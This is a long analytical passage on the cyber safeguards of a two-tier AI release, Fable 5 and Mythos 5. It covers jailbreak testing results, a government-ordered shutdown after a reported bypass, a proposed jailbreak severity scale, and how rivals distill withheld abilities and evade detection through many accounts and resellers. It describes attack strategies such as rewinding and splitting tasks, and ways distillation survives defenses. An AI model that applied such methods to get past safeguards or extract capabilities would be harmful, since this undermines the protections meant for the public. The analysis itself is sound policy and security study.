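The safeguards measurably reduce the public version's performance for customers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's own results for the September update, Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the public version lost 5.1 points to its cyber safeguards on tasks unrelated to security. paddo also recounts that when Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought Anthropic had made it less capable. An outside benchmark company found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. If false alarms are more common on hard tasks,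 the 5% figure understates the effect on the customers with the most reason to pay for Fable.

### The tests before launch

To test the cyber safeguards, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, building ransomware or compromising a target system. It chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Most of the testers in the table below worked from these tasks, but AISI and the unnamed partner tested as they saw fit.

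| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, with the security company Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable completion |
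| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | Single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable complied with none |
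| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task, restarting when blocked | 5% of short tasks completed |

The best-known of these results is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic's launch post reports more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. According to the system card, that figure is an estimate for the public contest, in which people attacked Opus 4.8. The contest used the same classifier as Fable but a different probe, because a probe has to be trained on the model it reads. One thousand hours across 100,000 attempts averages 36 seconds each, so most attempts were probably quick. Participants could not automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block, but real attackers might do both.

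Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and break a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, so the 5% for Fable is a large improvement. The tasks were mostly simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

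The unnamed partner's result of zero and AISI's success within hours both concern single requests to Fable. The results probably differ because the partner used jailbreaks that were already public, which Anthropic could train against, while AISI's specialists developed a new one. Resistance to known techniques matters because most would-be attackers can't invent their own, but it offers little protection against a capable intelligence service or criminal group.

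AISI's result is the most informative about such attackers. Its team attacked the real model with the final safeguards, and after about two days could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack. When Fable was released, the team was still working on changes that might let it complete whole tasks. AISI cautioned that these were interim results and that it had spent much of the time adapting its methods to long agentic tasks, so the time taken is not a fair measure of how Fable compares with other models.

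Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promised quick repairs if a universal jailbreak became public. On that view, the safeguards delay attackers, and what an attacker gains depends on how quickly Anthropic notices and responds. On June 30 the company wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but by then the public had been able to use the model for only three days.

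These results describe the June launch and may not apply to later models. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, and that testing had found no jailbreak of critical severity. Mowshowitz (2026) confirms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the current pair still differs only in its safeguards. But a new model needs new probes, so Fable 5.2's resistance has to be tested separately.

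Comparisons with OpenAI are harder still. OpenAI's August test of GPT-5.6 Sol measured how often the model complies with offensive requests, not how long it withstands experts trying to break it. AISI tested the newer GPT-6 models with their cyber safeguards off, so its results don't show how strong those safeguards are.

### The shutdown in June

Claims of a jailbreak began almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one from a hacker who specializes in AI. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The important claim came from Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud business and is a Glasswing partner.

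Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, producing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, compiled press accounts of what followed. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday, June 11. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative. Politico quoted an unnamed source who said the government had asked the company for feedback.

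Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not told it of any national security threat beforehand. On Friday evening, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

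The White House described the same events differently. David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government then acted reluctantly and hoped Fable could return soon. Other officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Officials also reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, though Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

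Critics thought the government had overreached. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, called the move "simply cartoonish". Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad, because the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier decision to label it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that the government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model (CNAS, 2026). Two weeks after the order, it wrote that the severity of the flaw was still contested.

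### How serious was the flaw?

In its defense, Anthropic compared Fable with weaker models on the same problems. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and had given access only to routine defensive work in the safety margin.

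If those tests are right, taking Fable offline did not keep that information from anybody, since an attacker could have got it from several other models. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

The comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report were harmless enough, but it doesn't show that the technique could never have produced worse ones. Writing exploits is also on Anthropic's own list of high-risk work that Fable should not do, so the classifiers missed something they are supposed to stop, however simple the example was.

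The government seems to have cared more about the model behind the safeguards than about these outputs. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same national security risk, because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. On that reasoning, even a small weakness in the safeguards of a very capable model is alarming, whether or not it has let anything important through yet. That worry is reasonable for a few days, while experts find out how far the weakness extends, but it is a poor standard for keeping a model off the market. Every model has some jailbreaks, so the most capable one would always be at risk of suspension.

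The settlement fits Anthropic's account better. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and said the remaining cases might yield information too vague to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), Poireault notes that Anthropic admitted to more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure also applies to only one known technique and does not measure how well the classifier would block a new one.

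Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the shutdown. But the wording is Anthropic's, and such a general judgment doesn't show what CAISI tried or how long it spent.

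### Why the stronger version went offline too

Amazon had found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards. Glasswing partners were using Mythos 5 with those safeguards lifted, so the flaw gave them no new capabilities. They still lost access because the order covered both versions.

On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, five days before the public got Fable back. Those organizations had gone two weeks without Mythos 5. Other partners, including those abroad, were still waiting for it on June 30.

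This episode shows another way a public version can put the stronger one at risk, even though nobody stole or copied the stronger version. While only vetted partners had a Mythos-class model, a jailbreak by an outsider could not interrupt their work. Once the same model was on public sale, their access depended on how well Fable's classifiers worked and how officials reacted when they failed. A separate, weaker public model would probably have made it easier for the government to restrict one version without affecting the other.

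Anthropic has since promised to give government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks. That should make a repeat less likely, since officials would rely less on third parties to warn them after launch, but the two versions would still be linked.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed four criteria in its redeployment post and said it was working on a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners:

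- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

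Within days, Anthropic turned these into a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

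Capability gain is scored first, and a jailbreak that provides none is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

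On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon report would also score zero, because weaker models could do everything in it. With a shared scale, the two sides could have argued in June about the more specific question of whether that comparison with weaker models was sound. The scale might still not have satisfied officials worried about what the technique might unlock next.

The scale measures how much a failure adds to what is already available, so the same failure scores lower as other models improve. In June, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given an attacker hacking ability that no other public model offered. By late autumn, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's newer test networks. The same jailbreak would now score much lower, even though Fable 5's safeguards would have failed just as completely.

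Anthropic published the scale as an early draft and asked for criticism. In September, the company said that testers had found no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the name of the scale's top level, which suggests that Anthropic had begun to apply the scale to its own models. The statement does not rule out jailbreaks rated high or lower.

Anthropic also set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the program's openness. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models it affects. But the program pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks, so someone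 who breaks the biology safeguards can't use it. Most other developers exclude all jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, so researchers who find one have fewer ways to get it fixed before an attacker finds it.

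## How much can be learned from a model's answers?

A rival can try to reproduce some of the withheld abilities by buying ordinary answers from the public version and training its own model on them, without defeating any safeguards. Whether this works depends on what the answers contain and how much the withheld abilities have in common with the permitted ones.

### How distillation works

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the model's weights.

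To distill a model (the teacher), a developer sends it a large set of prompts and saves the answers. The developer then trains another model (the student) to respond to each prompt as the teacher did. The training objective depends on how much of the teacher the developer can see.

A developer that distills its own model can see all the probabilities. Call the teacher's probability for a token p(v) and the student's q(v). Training then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

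KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the developer adds up the results from every step of every answer. The divergence is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

An outsider usually gets only the text of the teacher's answers. The outsider's student model is trained to minimize the next-token loss, −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the student assigns to y, the token the teacher wrote. The loss is small when that probability is high.

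Suppose both models must continue the phrase "The program returned an". The teacher gives "error" a probability of 0.7, "answer" 0.2 and "exception" 0.1. The student gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.7 · log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.1), or about 0.21. From this one step, the student can learn how much it underrates "error" and overrates "answer".

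If the student is trained only on the teacher's output, "error", the loss is −log 0.4, about 0.92, and training makes "error" more likely. One time in five the teacher will output "answer" instead, and training will then move the student in the wrong direction.

These mistakes cancel out over many samples. The average next-token loss in the example is 1.01, of which 0.21 is the KL divergence and 0.80 comes from the randomness in the teacher's own choices. The student can't reduce the second part, so minimizing the loss also minimizes the KL divergence. The outsider loses the information about the words the teacher nearly chose, so it needs more text to learn the same thing. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) notes that the risk of distillation gives developers a reason to hide token probabilities.

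A model trained to imitate another model's answers (distillation) is often then trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

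Their explanation is that imitation and reinforcement learning do different jobs. The imitation loss heavily penalizes a student for giving very low probability to anything the teacher rates as likely, so the student ends up producing a wider range of solutions, including some bad ones. Reinforcement learning then makes the solutions that work more likely. It has trouble strengthening a solution that the model never produces, so even quite flawed answers from the teacher can give the student a useful start.

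### Why reasoning and grades are worth more than answers

Many current models write out their working at length, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. A student trained only on a final answer, such as "17", has very little to learn from and may just memorize it. The trace breaks the problem into hundreds of small predictions and also shows how the teacher checks its work and when it gives up on an approach. For agents, the text between tool calls is similarly useful, because the model often explains there what it has found and what it will try next.

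When a teacher model grades a student model's own attempts, the feedback also covers mistakes that the teacher would not have made. Imitation gives no guidance after such mistakes, because the student is trained only on the teacher's attempts. Grades also make reinforcement learning possible on tasks that no program can check, such as writing a clear report.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a rival can ask for the reasoning behind a grade as well as the score. The explanation shows which criteria the model being copied uses, how it finds errors and how it weighs those errors against each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one campaign that used Claude as a grader for a rival's reinforcement learning. A grade can be a single number, so defenses that shorten or reword the model's text may hardly affect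 it.

### Measuring what the student gained

The usual measure of success is the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Suppose the student scores 20 on a hacking test and the teacher scores 80. If the student scores 35 after training on the teacher's answers, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, so the gap recovered is 25%.

The percentage depends on the teacher's score as well as the student's gain. If the teacher had scored only 50, the same 15 points would have counted as 50%. The percentage also doesn't show whether the student can now do something dangerous. If a student scoring 30 could break into a poorly defended hospital, recovering 25% of the gap would be enough. And extra training on any good material, such as textbooks, might have produced some of the 15 points, so a fair test also trains a copy of the student on something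 other than the teacher's answers.

### Can harmless answers teach a withheld ability?

Fable 5 sends requests for exploits to Opus 4.8, so a collection of Fable's own answers should contain very few exploits. Even if its classifiers never missed such a request, the rival would still have Fable's full-strength answers on most other subjects, especially programming. Could a student model learn to write exploits from those answers?

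There is a good argument that hacking skill could come, at least in part, from learning ordinary programming. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unexpected input, test its guess, read the error and try again, perhaps for hours. Debugging involves the same steps. The results overlap too, since a programmer who fixes a crash often adds a test that triggers it, and many exploits start from an input that makes a program crash. This fits Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, where removing security material from the later stages of training left most of the model's improvement in hacking intact.

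The rival may also be able to do the rest of the training itself. Public databases describe thousands of old flaws, and a computer can often check whether an exploit worked, so writing exploits is a suitable task for reinforcement learning. If the results of Javaheri and colleagues carry over from mathematics, the harmless answers would only have to make the student good enough that some of its attempts succeed.

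The argument against learning much from a model's answers is that imitation teaches only what the answers contain, and ordinary coding answers rarely show how to get around a browser's defenses or combine several small flaws into one attack. A student model much smaller than its teacher may also pick up the style of the answers without the judgment behind them.

In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.6 almost never finished an exploit, though it already coded well, while Mythos Preview often did. If the ability to write exploits appears only near the top of the range of coding skill, a student model that recovers half of the coding gap may recover hardly any of the hacking gap. But a student that starts just below that level might need very little help to reach it.

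Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning a model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers let it recover part of a withheld ability, and that it recovered more when the safeguarded model, or teacher, was stronger. They did not study hacking, so their figures can't be assumed to apply to it. The effect of the teacher's strength is still worrying for a two-tier release, because each new public version is a better teacher than the last, even if its safeguards are just as good.

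Some evidence on hacking comes from Anthropic's own tests. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of that document, says that the company trained base models (models without the usual later training) on transcripts from its live service. Anthropic found that its defenses clearly reduced these models' gains on tests of agentic coding and hacking, so training on the transcripts must have improved their hacking. The transcripts may have included some security work, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than a test with purely harmless answers would be.

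Some of the ability probably transfers, though these results don't show how much. A better cyber classifier wouldn't prevent this, because the skill is learned from answers the classifier is supposed to let through. To prevent it, the developer would have to give worse answers about ordinary programming, which is a large part of what its customers pay for.

### What a large collection costs

Suppose a rival collects 28.8 million answers of 2,000 tokens each. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, those 57.6 billion tokens cost $2.88 million. If each prompt also contains 2,000 tokens, the input adds about $0.58 million. The input could cost much more for agentic work, because agents resend a lot of earlier text with each step.

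This would be a very large collection. In February, Anthropic attributed a little over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies combined. A few million dollars is still much less than it costs to train a frontier model.

A useful collection of transcripts may also be far smaller. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the rival gets roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and its model really improves on high-risk agentic tests. The output for 10,000 long agentic transcripts, at 100,000 tokens each, would cost $50,000. A price high enough to deter a well-funded company would drive away most honest customers first.

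### Detecting coordinated accounts

A single request made to collect training data can look like any customer's request. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. Anthropic looks for high volume on a few narrow subjects, repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and synchronized timing. It also exchanges technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies.

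Rivals respond by spreading their requests across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer might reach within weeks. Some of the traffic came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

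Javaheri and colleagues think existing detection methods of this kind probably catch campaigns only in hindsight. Closing an account then stops further collection, but the rival keeps the answers it already has. The researchers still see more promise in examining groups of requests than in changing individual answers, and they call for systems that can examine those groups in real time.

For honest users, the main drawbacks of this defense are less privacy and more paperwork. The developer has to keep records long enough to compare requests across accounts, and Anthropic has tightened identity checks on student, security research and startup accounts because fraudsters used those account types most often. Customers who pass the checks still get the model's best answers, so this is one of the less burdensome defenses.

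### Hiding or summarizing the reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Anthropic goes further with Fable 5. According to rud.is, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrites passages of 50 to 500 tokens between tool calls as shorter paraphrases. In tests of the summaries and paraphrases, student models' gains in hacking and coding dropped, while results in biology were mixed. A bug weakened the paraphrasing on one service for a few days after launch, and Anthropic calls the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

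Even the good results may overstate the protection. Anthropic measured its student models right after they had learned from the transcripts. Javaheri and colleagues argue that this is too early, because a serious rival would go on to use reinforcement learning. In their tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, students that started from summarized reasoning were at first behind those that started from the full traces, but did about as well after reinforcement learning.

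Those experiments used only mathematics problems and students with at most 3 billion weights, so they don't establish that the same would happen with a frontier-sized student and long coding tasks. But the proposed explanation is general, because a rival can learn how the model solved a problem from the same summary that a customer can. If a mathematician asks for a proof, the developer can't leave out steps to hinder a rival without making the proof less useful to the mathematician.

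Replacing raw reasoning with summaries also disadvantages honest users. A programmer whose agent has broken something would like to know exactly why, and a summary may omit the mistake. Summaries can also serve a useful purpose unrelated to distillation by hiding passwords and access keys that appear in the raw reasoning.

### Fallback for suspected distillation

When Fable 5's distillation classifier sends a request to Opus 4.8, a rival collecting answers to train its own model gets them from a weaker model. This matters a lot for exploits, where Opus 4.8 is far behind, but Opus 4.8 is still a good model to learn from for much ordinary programming. Because Anthropic tells users about the switch, the rival can also discard the weaker answers and keep Fable's.

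The cyber classifier may protect the withheld abilities more than the distillation classifier does, because it keeps worked examples of hacking out of the collected answers. Javaheri and colleagues consider this kind of limit sensible because it covers one dangerous subject and leaves the rest of the service alone. The cyber classifier reportedly stopped one rival that wanted to use Fable to improve its own model's hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, lists only one misuse case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, a case of distillation.

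Fallback measurably affects customers, although most of it probably has nothing to do with distillation. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, saw Fable 5 fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, according to the newsletter article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Most of these were science questions, which suggests that the biology and chemistry classifier was responsible. False alarms from the distillation classifier would presumably affect people whose work resembles a rival's, such as those who run benchmarks or generate test data in bulk.

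### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. When several words would do equally well, the model normally chooses among them at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the previous few words determine the choice. Readers can't see the difference, but someone with the key can check whether a long passage fits the pattern.

Anthropic announced in August that it would watermark text from future Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with European Union law as the reason and does not mention using watermarks against distillation. Watermarks would not stop distillation. They might help show that a rival's training data came from Claude, but only if an investigator could examine that data, and they do not identify the account that requested the text.

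The watermark is also weakest in code, where a rival has most to gain, because code often has to be exact and the model has few choices in which to leave a pattern. A complete rewrite removes the watermark from any kind of text. Honest users lose almost nothing, though. Google DeepMind, which developed the method, tested it on part of its Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings.

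### Altering answers so that they teach less

The most ambitious defense tries to make answers that are useful to a reader but bad for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* introduced the best-known version in April 2025. The developer uses a stand-in student to estimate, for each possible next token, how much training on it would harm a student's performance. The teacher then chooses harmful tokens somewhat more often than it otherwise would. In simplified form, its new probabilities are

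p′(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(λ · d(v))

where d(v) is the estimated harm to the student and λ sets the strength of the defense. With λ at zero, the teacher writes normally. As λ rises, the text teaches less, but the teacher also chooses more tokens that it would usually have avoided.

Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions nearly caught up with a student trained on unaltered text, and they did better than one that had never seen the teacher's answers. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and it made the teacher too poor to sell. Even a 10% loss would probably be unacceptable to a company with competitors.

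Later researchers found that the teacher's test scores understate the harm to readers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, nonsense tokens and endless repetition, while another method makes the reasoning jump abruptly between topics. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases where the final answer was right but the reasoning was incoherent or switched languages halfway through. Both papers propose less damaging ways to alter the text.

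*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the reasoning while keeping its content for readers. The method reduced how much students learned, including those with up to 32 billion weights. But if the rewritten text still contains all the information, a rival may be able to recover most of the benefit with further training, as happened with the summaries. Until someone tests these methods after reinforcement learning and on frontier-sized models, there is little reason to rely on them to protect a stronger version.

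### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Anthropic meant Fable's limits on suspected distillation to be visible from the start. But at launch the system card described a related safeguard, hidden from users, against building rival frontier models.

Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would make Fable less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Fable would not tell the user or fall back to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

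Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without adequate safeguards. This concern differs from distillation, since a company can use Fable to design its training software without training on Fable's answers. But the two overlap in practice, because both involve rivals using the public version to catch up.

Critics objected mostly to the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic had every right to use the visible filters, though they were frustrating, but called the hidden limits the damaging part of the story. WinBuzzer (2026) explained that if a developer secretly weakens some answers, people testing the model can't tell a policy decision from a real limit on its ability.

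Anthropic apologized and reversed the policy within two days. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the original decision a serious mistake and attributed the change to a massive negative reaction. On June 11, Anthropic wrote in a revised system card that requests about frontier model development fall back to an Opus model, as requests on other flagged subjects do. It kept the restriction, which it described as narrow and aimed at work such as building large-scale training systems or designing AI chips.

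The reversal weakened security. A rival that doesn't know its answers are worse may spend money training on them, while one that sees a notice can rephrase the request or discard the answer. The same trade-off applies to any method that secretly makes answers less useful for training. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without harming legitimate customers. If it applied them selectively and in secret, a customer that a classifier mistook for a rival would get worse answers and have no way of finding out.

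## Have rivals copied a public version and gained the withheld abilities?

Anthropic has accused four Chinese developers of secretly collecting Claude's answers on a large scale. All four campaigns took place before Fable 5 came out, so the answers came from weaker models. In July 2026 the White House accused one of the four, Moonshot, of copying Fable 5 itself to build Kimi K3. In tests that month, K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. Moonshot's next model caught up with Mythos 5 on some hacking tests in the autumn, but nobody has shown publicly how much of that progress came from Claude's answers.

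### The campaigns before Fable 5

In February, Anthropic attributed 16 million suspicious exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and more than three-quarters of them to MiniMax alone. In June, it accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of a campaign larger than the other three companies' campaigns combined.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
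| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for reinforcement learning, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Synchronized accounts with shared payment methods; request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |
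| Alibaba (Qwen) | 28.8 million | Software engineering and agentic reasoning | Anthropic describes the operators as affiliated with Alibaba |

Anthropic said it had high confidence in the February attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Uren (2026) notes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Google and OpenAI made similar accusations that month. All three companies have a commercial interest in making these accusations, but the details about DeepSeek's and Moonshot's staff are unusually specific.

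Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival that already has accounts can therefore start copying a new public version almost immediately.

Anthropic described the Alibaba campaign in a June 10 letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the campaign used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts from April 22 to June 5, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. On those figures, the campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account.

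Anthropic told the senators that distillation would help China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner. But only approved organizations could use Mythos Preview during those weeks, so the operators presumably collected answers from the Opus models then on public sale. Anthropic's Firefox tests had shown that those models were poor at writing exploits, so a rival could learn little about it from their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* says the operators concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning. Any help toward Mythos-level hacking must have been mostly indirect, through better general coding.

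The number of answers a developer collects is a poor guide to how good its models become. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* listed the eight laboratories with the best models. Moonshot came third, and Z.AI, which Anthropic had not named in either accusation, came fifth. MiniMax did not make the list, although it had collected almost four times as many answers as Moonshot. Z.AI may have run a campaign that Anthropic missed, and the answers may have improved MiniMax's models without making them competitive.

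Some Chinese researchers write openly about training models on the outputs of US models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In a separate review, Reuters found that Chinese military researchers had trained defense systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

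These documents are the strongest evidence of copying because the people who did it wrote them. But the projects in the larger review were small and used older teacher models such as o1 and GPT-4o, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could copy Mythos-level hacking ability.

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

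### The resellers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so many people there buy access from resellers, which pass their requests to Claude through accounts registered elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* summarizes an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found access on sale for as little as a tenth of the official price. Fraud keeps some prices down. Resellers also store their customers' requests and Claude's answers and sell them as training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that selling these records is the real business and that the cheap access is mostly a way to attract customers.

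At the official price, 28.8 million answers of 2,000 tokens each from Fable 5 would cost $2.88 million. At a tenth of that price, they would cost $288,000, which even a small company could afford.

The trade in records also makes copying harder to trace. A developer that buys records needs no accounts of its own, so Anthropic sees only ordinary use by programmers, students and hobbyists. The campaigns Anthropic has named may therefore account for only part of what its rivals have obtained from Claude. The records may also be better training material than answers to invented prompts, because they include long coding sessions in which a person checked the result.

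The market has drawbacks for a rival, though. German researchers audited 17 of these services and found that substituting cheaper models was widespread. On a medical test, access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while the official service scored almost 84%. A company that buys "Fable" records may therefore be training on a much weaker model's answers. Requests that do reach Fable still go through Anthropic's machines, so the reseller's customers face the same cyber classifiers as everyone else.

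Uren doubts that the US government can do much about this market. The market serves so many kinds of customers that it would survive even if AI companies stopped buying records. Two days after Fable 5 returned to public sale in July, Uren thought it likely that resellers were already trying to get access to it.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a rival can gain the withheld abilities by copying a public version. Moonshot, which had allegedly copied earlier Claude models, released K3 on July 16, five weeks after Fable 5's launch. Two government institutes measured its hacking ability within days.

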